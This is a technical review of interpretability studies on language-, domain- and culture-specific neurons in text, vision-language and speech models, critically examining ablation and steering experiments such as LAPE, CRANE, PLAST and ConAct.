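The best evidence that LAPE's neurons are necessary comes from Tang and colleagues. They chose the neurons on Wikipedia text, then asked LLaMA-2-70B general questions in six languages while setting different neurons to zero. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The last column of the table averages over the five tests in which they switched off another language's neurons.

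| Language of the questions | No change | Random neurons off | Own neurons off | Another language's neurons off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.60 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.70 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.30 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.49 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.63 |

Scores in each language fell most when that language's own neurons were switched off. The average drop was 1.39 points, compared with 0.63 for another language's neurons and almost nothing for random ones. In one example, the model answered a question in simplified Chinese with a mix of traditional characters and English phrases.

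However, the neurons are less language-specific than their labels suggest. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Spanish score by 1.02 points and the Vietnamese score by 0.96. The Spanish neurons mattered slightly more for French than for Spanish, and the Japanese neurons slightly more for Chinese than for Japanese.

The random control is also lenient, because most random neurons are less active than those that pass LAPE's activity threshold. Some of the difference in effect between the two groups could therefore come from activity alone. But activity can't explain why each language depends most on its own neurons, so this pattern is stronger evidence for the labels than the difference from random neurons.

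### CRANE

Le and Li argue that researchers should choose neurons by their effect on the output in the first place. Their method, CRANE, starts from the model's output and works backwards through the layers, dividing the output score among the neurons that contributed to it. This gives each neuron a *relevance* for each input. The method then calculates the kurtosis of the neuron's relevance $R$ over many inputs in one language:

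$$\mathrm{kurtosis}(R) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R - \mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high if a few inputs have extreme values. CRANE selects neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and lower kurtosis in the others.

Kurtosis is an odd way to find neurons that a language needs. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one Vietnamese sentence in 100 and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. If its relevance is 1 on half the sentences and 0 on the rest, its kurtosis is only 1. Adding 10 to every relevance value leaves the kurtosis unchanged, so the score does not reflect the neuron's average contribution. Le and Li present kurtosis only as a way to find candidates and rely on ablation to test them.

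One experiment set the selected neurons in LLaMA2-7B to zero and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in three languages. For comparison, it switched off the same number of LAPE neurons and the same number of random neurons.

| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Specificity score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.458 | 0.347 | 0.372 | – |
| Vietnamese, LAPE | 0.455 | 0.338 | 0.383 | 0.000 |
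| Vietnamese, CRANE | 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.223 | 0.475 |
| Random control for Vietnamese | 0.449 | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.060 |
| Chinese, LAPE | 0.459 | 0.341 | 0.378 | 0.034 |
| Chinese, CRANE | 0.437 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.078 |
| Random control for Chinese | 0.438 | 0.317 | 0.360 | 0.153 |

The last column is a measure that Le and Li call LangSpec-F1. It combines two fractions:

$$P = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{target}} + \Delta_{\text{other}}}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{target}}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

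Here $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the drop in the target language's score, $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the largest drop in any other language's score, and $S_{\text{target}}$ is the target language's original score. For CRANE's Vietnamese neurons, the drops are 0.149 in Vietnamese and 0.106 in English, so $P$ is 0.58, $R$ is 0.40 and the combined score is 0.475.

CRANE's Vietnamese neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but they are only moderately specific to Vietnamese. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 0.25, and only the part of a score above that reflects any ability. Measured this way, the model lost all of its ability in Vietnamese, about two thirds in Chinese and half in English.

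The result for Chinese is worse. Switching off CRANE's Chinese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by 0.038 and the Chinese score by only 0.016. Switching off random neurons lowered the Chinese score about twice as much, and the random neurons also scored higher on Le and Li's own measure. These results give no reason to call CRANE's neurons Chinese-specific. Drops this small may be mostly noise, because the original Chinese score was less than 0.1 above guessing, and a single random set isn't enough to tell.

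The neurons LAPE identified had less effect than random ones in most of these tests. The slight rise in Vietnamese accuracy could be chance, but there was no large drop.

### Can the choice of test explain the disagreement?

Tang and colleagues found that LAPE's neurons matter, but Le and Li found that they hardly do. One possible reason for the difference is that a multiple-choice test requires a model to understand Vietnamese but not to write it. Many of LAPE's neurons are in the last layers, where the model selects its output words, so they might affect only writing.

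Mondal and colleagues found evidence for this idea by switching off the same neurons on two kinds of task. In XNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it finds the exact words in a passage that answer a question. They first trained the models on each task in English. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with LAPE's neurons for the test language set to zero.

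| Model and language | XNLI, before | XNLI, after | XQuAD, before | XQuAD, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.2 | 39 | 13 |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 76.1 | 74.9 | 38 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.8 | 41 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 75.0 | 74.4 | 38 | 23 |

Changing the neurons' activations had little effect on XNLI scores but a large effect on XQuAD scores. The experiment didn't compare this with changing randomly chosen neurons, and XQuAD may be easier to disrupt because one wrong word makes an answer count as wrong. The results still show that a test with a few fixed options, like XNLI, can miss effects that appear on other tests.

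This can't be the whole explanation, because Le and Li also tested open-ended writing. They used questions like Tang and colleagues' and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 10. Switching off LAPE's Vietnamese neurons raised the Vietnamese score from 1.9 to 2.3, and switching off its Chinese neurons raised the Chinese score from 2.4 to 2.7. These scores started near the minimum, so they had little room to fall. The chat version of the model had more room to fall, and switching off LAPE's neurons changed its score from 7.0 to 7.3 in Vietnamese and from 6.8 to 6.7 in Chinese.

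Model size is another possible explanation, since Tang and colleagues graded answers from the 70-billion-parameter model and Le and Li used the 7-billion-parameter one. But Tang and colleagues also measured the smaller model's *perplexity*, and LAPE's neurons did mainly affect their own language in that test. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10.

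Perplexity can detect smaller effects than graded answers. Suppose switching off some neurons lowers the probability of the correct Vietnamese word from 0.60 to 0.50, and no other word is above 0.30. Perplexity rises, but a model that always picks the most likely word still writes the same sentence. LAPE's neurons may therefore have a small effect in the 7B model and a larger one in the 70B model. Measuring perplexity with Le and Li's sets of neurons would test this directly.

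CRANE also had its best result in the chat model. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the model's score from 7.0 to 4.9 in Vietnamese and from 6.8 to 5.5 in Chinese, but only from 8.0 to 7.9 in English. Le and Li had chosen these neurons in the base model, so the effect persisted after further training. The English neurons were much less specific. Switching them off lowered the score by 2.0 points in English and 3.8 in Vietnamese.

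### Neurons that all languages share

"General" neurons need testing too. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, gave models the same questions in ten languages and recorded which neurons were active at the last token of each. For each question they sorted the neurons into four types: active in all ten languages ("all-shared"), in some, in exactly one, or in none. They then set each type to zero. These are some of the results for the model BLOOMZ-7B on XNLI:

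| Neurons switched off | Share of all neurons | English accuracy | German accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 53.8% | 41.8% |
| Active in all languages | 9.9% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| Active in some languages | 10.3% | 52.9% | 40.4% |
| Active in one language | 3.1% | 53.7% | 41.7% |
| Active in no language | 76.7% | 36.6% | 31.6% |
| Random | 15% | 53.1% | 41.8% |
| Random | 75% | 36.0% | 28.7% |

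The 91.6% decrease that Wang and colleagues highlight is the drop in German from 41.8% to 3.5%. XNLI has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%. At 3.5%, the model has probably stopped giving recognizable answers, so the figure doesn't measure how much understanding of German it lost.

The random neurons are again a weak control. All-shared neurons are active by definition, while about 77% of random neurons are inactive in every language, and setting an inactive neuron to zero changes little. A fairer control would use the same number of neurons, equally active on the German question but inactive in at least one other language. Without it, we can't tell whether the effect of switching off all-shared neurons comes from their being shared or just from their being active.

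Switching off random neurons sometimes hurt performance too. In a second task, the model answered questions in one language using new facts stated in English. Switching off a random 5% of neurons lowered accuracy in Russian from 30.6% to 0.8%, compared with 1.9% when the all-shared neurons were switched off. Accuracy in English stayed at 96%. The drop in Russian contradicts Wang and colleagues' description of the effect of random ablation as minimal.

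Their labels also differ from those in studies such as *MNAFT*, which give each neuron one permanent label. Wang and colleagues classified the neurons separately for each question and found that almost none kept the same type across all questions. A neuron that all languages share on one question may be inactive on another. The results therefore support the idea that languages share important computation, but not that a fixed set of general neurons carries it out.

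Rahmanisa and colleagues later used a related definition with fixed labels, selecting every neuron that was active on all sentences in a language. This produced large sets that overlapped heavily between languages. Forcing these neurons to high values generally made models worse at tasks in both the neurons' own language and others. Doing the same to the more selective neurons identified by LAPE did less harm. Widely shared neurons seem to matter, but boosting them is not a way to strengthen one language.

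In their study of script, Verma and colleagues intervened on language-specific neurons and found that the models' writing depended most on those unaffected by surface changes to the text, such as a change of script. A Hindi neuron that LAPE selects on both romanised Hindi and the original script therefore seems more likely to be necessary for writing Hindi than one it selects only on the original script.

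### Forcing a language on

Steering has produced more striking results than ablation. Gurgurov and colleagues tried to force Llama-3.1-8B to answer six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", in another language. The table shows how often they succeeded when they used LAPE to select 5% of the model's neurons.

| Change to the target language's neurons | On its own | With the question language's neurons at zero |
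| --- | --- | --- |
| Add their average activation in that language | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Replace their activation with that average | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| Add the difference from the average in other languages | 37.5% | 51.2% |

Adding to activations worked better than replacing them, probably because it preserves differences between inputs. The best method succeeded 42.3% of the time while changing only 1% of neurons. Languages common in training data, such as Chinese, Japanese and German, were easier to force than rarer ones.

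Gurgurov and colleagues didn't test random neurons as a control. This control matters less here than in ablation, because changing random neurons is unlikely to produce fluent Korean, but it would show how often any disturbance makes the model answer in a language other than the question's. An automatic classifier judged only the language of each answer, so a fluent but irrelevant answer also counted as a success.

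Rahmanisa and colleagues report much higher success, over 90% on average. They set each neuron to its highest average activation on any sentence in the target language. Their measure is also much easier to satisfy, because it counts any increase in the probability of the target-language answer relative to the original-language answer. If a Thai answer goes from a million times less likely than the Indonesian one to 900,000 times less likely, that counts as a success, even though the model would still answer in Indonesian.

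Their translation experiments are more informative. They asked SeaLLMs3-7B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, to translate English sentences "into the target language" without naming it. For French, the model scored 0.3 BLEU, and forcing its French neurons to high values raised the score to 25.0. When the instruction named French, the model scored 30.5 without the intervention and 29.1 with it. Forcing the neurons on could therefore replace an instruction to write French, but it didn't improve the translations when the model already had that instruction.

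Tang and colleagues' results show a similar gap between choosing a language and using it well. For Vietnamese, steering raised the share of answers in the right language from 60% to 97%, but the average grade fell slightly, from 3.70 to 3.57. Across the six languages, it rose only from 3.79 to 3.95.

### Steering and tuning for better performance

Mondal and colleagues tested whether language neurons could help a model apply what it learned in English to other languages. Forcing the neurons that LAPE identified for Vietnamese, Hindi or Urdu to their average activations in those languages raised XNLI accuracy by at most 0.4 points and often lowered it. On XQuAD, the same change raised scores in some cases and lowered them sharply in others.

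They also fine-tuned the neurons. Using English XNLI data, they trained small added matrices for the English neurons, the target language's neurons or both, and tested the models in the target language. These are the results for Llama 3.1:

| What they trained besides the attention layers | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No neurons | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| English neurons | 80.2 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
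| Target-language neurons | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Both | 80.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 |
| Ten random neurons per layer | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.8 |

The choice of neurons made no difference, but it was unlikely to, because every version also trained the attention layers, which seem to have been enough to learn the task. The training data were also in English. A Vietnamese neuron that is nearly inactive on English text outputs almost nothing there, so training on that text can't change it much. Fine-tuning LAPE's neurons did help in the earlier study of Maltese, Welsh and other languages with little training data, where the training text was in the target language. Mondal and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence against tuning language neurons on English data as a shortcut to better transfer, but weak evidence about whether the neurons are language-specific. They report neuron tuning only for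 XNLI, so its effect on XQuAD is unknown.

Gurgurov and colleagues argue that steering can improve performance. They added average activations without training the models on any task and saw gains on translation, reading and XNLI, often of at most 10–20%. But the XNLI baselines were very low. Mistral-Nemo scored about 33% in nearly every language, the level expected from guessing. Llama-3.1 scored 28.9% in Hindi and 13.0% in Urdu, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer.

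Hindi and Urdu also showed unusually large gains from boosting almost any language's neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that some neurons serve several purposes. A simpler explanation, at least for XNLI, is that many different disturbances made the model more likely to name one of the three options. Mondal and colleagues' models had already learned the task, so they could not improve this way.

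Rahmanisa and colleagues tested six models and found small effects when they boosted the neurons for the test's language. On XWinograd, a test of what pronouns refer to, average accuracy changed by −0.8 to +1.3 points. Boosting another language's neurons lowered it by 3.4 to 7.2 points.

### One neuron or many?

Neurons may be the wrong unit for this research because of *superposition*. A model can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a pattern across several neurons and each neuron takes part in several patterns. Suppose two neurons represent three languages:

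| Language | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German | 2 | 0 |
| French | −1 | 1.7 |
| Chinese | −1 | −1.7 |

Neuron 2 is positive only for French, so LAPE would call it a French neuron. But setting it to zero turns both French and Chinese into (−1, 0), so later layers can no longer distinguish them. Ablation would show damage in Chinese as well, even if LAPE and the ablation test both worked perfectly. Mondal and colleagues suspect that such overlap is why changing language neurons disrupted their models' tasks, but they didn't test this directly.

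Neurons can still be useful despite superposition. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest sets of units that carry out a task in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in the sentence, were enough to reproduce almost perfectly how the model chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Sets of features from sparse autoencoders, which are meant to undo superposition, were no smaller.

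Changing a single neuron can sometimes have a large effect. Arora, Wu and colleagues studied how a chat version of the model answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing one neuron in layer 23 made the state's name the most likely answer, instead of the capital's, for most of 50 questions. Automatic descriptions labeled some of the neurons involved in the Dallas question "English-specific" and others "multilingual".

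None of these studies found a single neuron that sets the output language by itself. Gurgurov and colleagues had more success when they boosted more neurons per language. Language control therefore seems to be spread over many neurons, so a claim about a set of German neurons is easier to defend than a claim about any one of them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues' method also offers a stricter test for such sets. They replaced a set's activations with averages to check whether the model needed the set, then kept the set and replaced all other neurons' activations to check whether it was sufficient. A language version would start with a French request and set only the German neurons to the values they take on the same request in German. If the model then answers in German, those values, which come from a real input rather than an average or an arbitrary constant, are enough to switch the language.

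## Evidence from models that process images and speech

Nearly all the ablation and steering experiments above used text-only models. A vision-language model also has a vision encoder, whose position in the model limits what "language-specific" can mean for its neurons.

### What a vision neuron can respond to

In the standard design, the user's request enters the model only after the vision encoder. If a user asks LLaVA or Qwen2.5-VL to translate the same advertisement into German and then into Chinese, every encoder neuron has the same activations both times. Researchers can therefore check their code by running LAPE on the encoder with identical pictures and different requested languages. Every neuron that is ever active should have the maximum entropy.

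The limit also applies within the language model, where each position receives information only from earlier positions. If the image comes before the instruction, as in LLaVA's usual prompt, the language model's activations at the image tokens are the same for every requested language. Only activations from the instruction onwards can differ.

InstructBLIP is a partial exception. Its connector, the Q-Former, is a small transformer that processes the instruction while extracting features from the image. Neurons in the Q-Former can therefore respond to the requested language, but neurons in the model's vision encoder can't.

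A vision neuron can be labelled as specific to a script or source language if its activation depends on the text in the picture, for example on Chinese characters, German umlauts or the layout of a page. The label is justified only to the extent that the neuron isn't responding to the rest of the picture.

A neuron can also be language-specific in its effect on the loss. Suppose a vision neuron has an activation of 2, and the gradient is −0.03 when the correct translation is German and −0.01 when it is Chinese. The Taylor scores are 0.06 and 0.02, although the activation is the same. For example, suppose a model is translating a sign that has the word "sheep" next to a drawing of two animals. German has different words for one sheep and several, while Chinese usually doesn't distinguish them. A neuron that detects two animals could therefore matter more for the German translation, even though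 it responds only to the image.

Li and colleagues sort vision neurons by such scores, so their "language-specific" vision neurons could be of either kind, or could reflect the different pictures in their six tasks. Wei and colleagues always translate from English captions, so a vision neuron's activation can differ between their language pairs only if the pictures differ.

A vision neuron can't be selective for a target language, but it can be more necessary for one than for another. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking the model to translate the same pictures into several languages. Any variation in a vision neuron's score across those languages would come from the gradient. The researchers could then switch the neuron off and check whether this harms German translations more than Chinese ones.

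### Counting active neurons

Fan and colleagues looked for language differences inside the language model instead. Their method, PLAST, starts with 100 questions about images from MMBench, each in Arabic, Turkish, Russian, Portuguese, Chinese and English. For each layer and each language $l$, it calculates

$$R_l = \frac{\text{number of active neurons}}{\text{number of neurons}}, \qquad O_l = \frac{|N_l \cap N_{\text{English}}|}{|N_{\text{English}}|}$$

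where $N_l$ is the set of neurons with a positive gate value for that language. $R_l$ is the share of neurons that are active, and $O_l$ is the share of the active English neurons that are also active for language $l$.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of active neurons fell with depth for the five non-English languages, while their overlap with English rose to a peak. Fan and colleagues call the layers before the peak language-specific. Among these, they selected the layers where $R_l$ had the highest variance across languages, which were the first five layers.

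The overlap depends on which neurons are active for each language, while the deviation depends only on how many are active. Suppose 300 of a layer's 1,000 neurons are active for Chinese and 300 for English. The overlap is 100% if these are the same neurons and 0% if they are two separate groups, but the deviation is zero in both cases because each language's share is 30%. A layer that uses entirely separate neurons for each language could therefore fail PLAST's second test.

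Overlap also has to be compared with the level expected by chance. If Chinese activated a random 30% of the neurons, these would include about 30% of the neurons that English activates, so the expected overlap is $R_l$. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the overlap rose in deeper layers while $R_l$ fell. Chance can't explain this, so the active neurons do seem to become more similar across languages in those layers.

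It is less clear that the early differences come from language. Fan and colleagues don't explain how they combined the activations at different positions. If a neuron counts as active when its gate is positive at any position, longer questions will have more active neurons. A neuron that is positive on a random 5% of tokens has a 64% chance of counting as active in a 20-token question and a 95% chance in a 60-token one. LLaVA-1.5's small vocabulary splits Arabic into many tokens, which could raise the Arabic counts. The picture supplies 576 tokens with identical activations for every language, so including them would make the languages look more alike.

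Le and Li's objection to activation-based selection applies here too, because Fan and colleagues did not switch any neurons off. They trained all the weights in the first five layers, including attention, to translate questions about images into English. The table shows average accuracy over the six languages on MMBench and a second test, MMMB. "Full fine-tuning" means training the projector and the whole language model on multilingual questions and answers.

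| Model | Test | Before | Full fine-tuning | PLAST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMBench | 52.6 | 54.0 | 56.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMMB | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | MMBench | 59.4 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | MMMB | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | MMBench | 47.9 | 51.7 | 53.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | MMMB | 49.8 | 52.5 | 53.8 |

The gains were largest in the languages the models handled worst. On MMBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 34.6 to 44.4 in Arabic, while its English score fell from 64.7 to 64.2. On MMMB, the same model got slightly worse in Portuguese and Chinese.

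The comparison with full fine-tuning doesn't isolate the choice of layers, because full fine-tuning used different training data. Fan and colleagues also varied the trained layers directly, and the first five gave better average accuracy than fewer layers, more layers or a random selection. This is good evidence for training early layers, but weaker evidence for using neuron counts to choose them, because Fan and colleagues trained the first five layers in every model and the rule "train the first five" would have produced the same results.

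A further experiment with LLaVA-1.5-7B trained only part of each selected layer. Training the feed-forward blocks alone gave 55.7 on MMBench, and training the attention components alone gave 52.8, barely above the starting score. That fits the idea that the feed-forward neurons matter most, but on MMMB both versions scored below the model without this training.

### Neurons for kinds of images and kinds of tokens

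*MMNeuron* was the first study to apply LAPE's entropy score to visual domains, comparing everyday photographs, medical images, documents, driving scenes, and satellite or aerial images. An image's domain is visible in the image itself, so vision neurons can respond to it without contradicting the limit above.

The study used about 20 million tokens per domain for LLaVA-NeXT and selected neurons separately in each part of the model. In LLaVA-NeXT's vision encoder, 465 neurons were specific to satellite and aerial images, 409 to documents and only 65 to everyday photographs. The domains also differ in their questions. Each driving question comes with several images and a prompt that gives the model a role to play, so a "driving neuron" in the language model could respond to the multiple images or to the role instructions.

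*MMNeuron* then set each domain's neurons to zero in all parts of the model at once and measured performance in that domain.

| Domain | LLaVA-NeXT, before | LLaVA-NeXT, after | InstructBLIP, before | InstructBLIP, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday photographs | 74.9 | 73.5 | 66.1 | 68.6 |
| Medical images | 34.4 | 34.5 | 28.1 | 30.9 |
| Driving scenes | 20.6 | 24.2 | 20.6 | 18.0 |
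| Satellite and aerial images | 42.5 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 33.6 |
| Documents | 59.2 | 57.0 | 24.0 | 23.8 |

The largest drop in accuracy was 4.0 points, and four of the ten scores rose. *MMNeuron* concludes that the models don't make full use of domain-specific information. These results could also mean that the selected neurons are unimportant or that other neurons do the same job. The accuracy tests don't include random neurons or neurons from other domains for comparison, so even the 4.0-point drop may not be specific to satellite and aerial images.

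The rise in LLaVA-NeXT's driving score from 20.6 to 24.2 looks like an error. The score was also 24.2 when only the connector's neurons were off, although this changed the model's final hidden states by 0.0%. Both models have the same starting score of 20.6. It is more likely that this starting score is wrong than that the driving neurons make the model worse at driving questions.

Another method sorts neurons by the kind of token they respond to. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, examined all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They ran 23,000 images with detailed descriptions through the model and kept, for each neuron, the 50 examples that activated it most strongly.

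Each neuron's activations were rescaled so that the maximum was 10 and negative values became 0. An example counted as visual if more than four image tokens scored above 2, and as textual if more than two text tokens scored above 3. An example could meet both conditions or neither. A neuron's type was fairly clear if over 80% of its examples were of one type. By this standard, 5.4% of neurons were visual, 14.2% textual, 5.5% multimodal and 5.7% "unknown". The remaining neurons, about 69%, had no clear type.

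Visual and text neurons were most common in early and middle layers, and multimodal neurons in late layers. One multimodal neuron responded both to doughnuts in a picture and to the word "doughnuts" in its description. Such a neuron could help a model translate an image. However, the labels "visual", "text" and "multimodal" don't distinguish between languages, so a text neuron might respond to English alone or to text in any language.

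The "unknown" label depends heavily on the thresholds. A neuron that responds strongly to only one word in each description would be labelled unknown, because one token isn't enough for an example to count as textual. When Xu and colleagues removed the 14.6% of neurons most likely to be unknown, accuracy on questions about images fell from 65.6% to 58.9%. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 54.3%. Unknown neurons therefore matter less than average, but they still contribute to accuracy. Xu and colleagues did not remove the visual, text or multimodal neurons, so their evidence on those types is only observational.

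Some evidence from model editing suggests that a model's knowledge depends on how it receives a question. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied methods for updating facts in vision-language models. After an edit that paired an image with text, a model often gave the new answer when it received the same pair, but the old answer when it received only the image or only the text. A test with combined inputs can therefore fail to show that an intervention changed only one route to an answer.

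### Culture, language and image content

The strongest ablation study of vision-language models in this area concerns culture. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2026) used CVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures from many countries. One question shows an Indian sweet made from sesame and jaggery and asks on what occasion people typically eat it.

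CVQA labels each question with a country and a language, such as "Ireland–Irish". Zhao, Choenni and colleagues combined some of these pairs, for example all those from India, to get 25 cultural groups. They gave the models every question in English, so differences between the groups can't come from the language of the prompt. They used 5,178 questions to choose neurons and 5,196 others to test them.

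Their new method is called *contrastive activation margin* (ConAct). Like LAPE, it starts with the share of tokens on which a neuron's gate value is positive. It then subtracts the second-highest share from the highest:

$$\text{ConAct} = P^{(1)} - P^{(2)}$$

ConAct assigns a neuron only to the culture where it is active on the highest share of tokens. Neuron A from the LAPE example, active on 60% of tokens in one group and 5% in the others, would score 0.55. Neuron D, which LAPE's activity filter removed, would score 0.49, and the nearly inactive neuron C would score 0.0055. ConAct therefore avoids two of LAPE's problems without a separate filter. But a neuron active on 60% of tokens for both Chile and Mexico and 5% elsewhere would score zero.

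For each culture, the researchers set the gate values of the top 1% of neurons to zero. They then compared the damage to that culture with the average damage to the others. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Random neurons | LAPE, own culture | LAPE, other cultures | ConAct, own culture | ConAct, other cultures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.6 | −5.5 | −0.6 |
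| Pangea-7B | +1.0 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −4.3 | −0.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −0.5 | −4.4 | −4.4 | −1.4 | −0.6 |

In the first two models, ConAct's neurons clearly matter more for their own culture. Neurons selected for other cultures are a better control than random neurons, because the same method selected them. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, switching off a culture's own neurons changed about 13% of the answers. With around 150 questions per culture, the standard error is roughly 3 points for one culture but well below 1 point for the average over 25 cultures.

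In the LLaVA model, the effect was much smaller. Deactivating the neurons LAPE selected did more damage there, but equally to all cultures. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues used a slightly different version of LAPE from the one in the language studies. They first pooled neurons with low entropy, then chose those that were active most often for each culture. A neuron that is often active for one culture is usually often active for several, so the lists for different cultures probably overlap a lot. The poor result is therefore only weak evidence against LAPE itself.

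The selected neurons are also less exclusive than "culture-sensitive" might suggest. The method selects 1% of the language model's neurons for each of 25 cultures, with no overlap, so it assigns about a quarter of all neurons to some culture. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average neuron's activation probability had a standard deviation of only 0.015 across cultures. Many selected neurons must therefore be only slightly more likely to activate for their assigned culture than for others, and the damage may come from thousands of these small differences combined.

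The design separates culture from the language of the prompt, but not from the content of the pictures. Photographs from Japan and Norway show different food, streets and clothes, and some contain writing in the local script. ConAct counts image tokens as well as text tokens, and a picture usually supplies far more tokens than a short question. A "Japanese" neuron could therefore respond to noodles or Japanese characters. Even in English, the answer options include some local vocabulary, such as the names of Indian festivals.

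CVQA also has several questions about some pictures. If two questions about one picture were in different halves of the data, neurons that respond to that picture could score well in the test. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues don't say whether they kept such questions together.

Two smaller experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-7B compare country and language more directly. The first covers six Indian groups with different languages. Switching off a group's own neurons changed its accuracy by between −3 and +4 points, which could easily be due to chance with only 100 to 143 questions per group. The second covers seven Spanish-speaking countries. Switching off a country's own neurons lowered accuracy by 6.8 points for Mexico, 5.1 for Chile and 2.3 for Uruguay, and had smaller effects for the other four countries. But switching off one country's neurons often changed 7.5% to 12% of the answers about another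 country, nearly as many as Chile's and Uruguay's neurons changed for their own countries.

This suggests that the neurons depend more on what people photograph in a country than on its language, as expected when all the prompts are in English. A stronger test of whether they are tied to culture would be to switch off the same neurons while the model answers text-only questions. If switching off neurons chosen with pictures of Indian sweets also made the model worse at answering written questions about Indian festivals, those neurons would be involved in more than recognizing what is in a picture.

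The paper is inconsistent about where the neurons lie. The introduction places them mainly in mid-to-late layers, but the detailed results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B mention the first layer and layers 6 to 8, with few in deeper layers.

### Language neurons in speech and text

Speech lets researchers separate language from content more cleanly, because they can record the same sentence in several languages. A speech encoder's main input is language, unlike a vision encoder's, so its neurons can respond directly to whether someone is speaking German or Chinese.

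In *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models*, Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026) used 1,000 sentences in German, Spanish, French, Mandarin and Japanese from FLEURS, a collection of parallel speech. They replaced the recordings with synthetic speech in a single voice, so that the language couldn't be identified from the speaker or background noise. The synthetic Mandarin had occasional pronunciation errors, a small remaining difference between the languages.

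One study examined SeamlessM4T v2, which has separate encoders for speech and text and a shared text decoder, and Qwen2-Audio, which feeds speech into an ordinary language model. It ranked neurons by average precision, following Kojima and colleagues, and repeated the ranking at several points as the model generated its output. In SeamlessM4T v2, it counted units in attention and normalization components as neurons, as well as those in feed-forward blocks.

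To find neurons that represent the input language, the study had SeamlessM4T and Qwen2-Audio translate every language into English, so that only the input language varied. It then compared the top 1,000 neurons for speech with the top 1,000 for text. In Qwen2-Audio, 45–47% of the neurons selected for one kind of input were also selected for the other, well above the roughly 15% found for random neurons in both models. In SeamlessM4T, the overlap was only 5–7%, which is below that baseline.

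In Qwen2-Audio, all the overlap was between lists for the same language. In SeamlessM4T, the same-language share of the overlap, corrected for chance, was 0.46 at the first word piece and about 0.2 later. But control neurons from the middle of the ranking had a share of 0.81 at the first word piece, so the 0.46 is poor evidence of a special link between, say, German speech and German text.

Nakai and colleagues suggest that the models' speech encoders explain the difference. Qwen2-Audio's encoder comes from Whisper, which OpenAI trained to turn speech into text, while SeamlessM4T's encoder was first trained on speech alone. They call this explanation speculative, and two models are too few to test it.

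To find neurons that control the output language, the researchers used speech recognition, where the model transcribes speech and the output language changes with the input. They set the 1,000 highest-ranked and 1,000 lowest-ranked neurons to their median values for another language. They then tested the same neurons on a text task in which the model repeats a written sentence. The table shows the percentage of SeamlessM4T's output in the other language's script, with neurons chosen at the sixth or eleventh generation step.

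| Change | Speech recognition, step 6 | Speech recognition, step 11 | Text repetition, step 6 | Text repetition, step 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German to Chinese | 75.0 | 85.8 | 16.8 | 31.7 |
| German to Japanese | 60.9 | 83.3 | 14.2 | 22.9 |
| Chinese to German | 91.7 | 95.6 | 50.5 | 59.0 |
| Japanese to French | 33.6 | 43.8 | 11.5 | 24.0 |

Random neurons from the same components, mid-ranked neurons, and neurons chosen at the first step had almost no effect. Neurons chosen with speech also change the output for written input, so speech and text seem to share part of the mechanism that controls language.

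The script alone can't show whether the text makes sense, or whether text in Latin letters is French or German. Nakai and colleagues therefore read 100 outputs from attempts to switch the model between German and Chinese. The outputs rarely contained tokens in unrelated languages, but their quality was low. In speech recognition at step 11, five of ten outputs became repetitive, and four of the other five kept their meaning. Intervening on the neurons can clearly push the model towards a language, but it often garbles the sentence.

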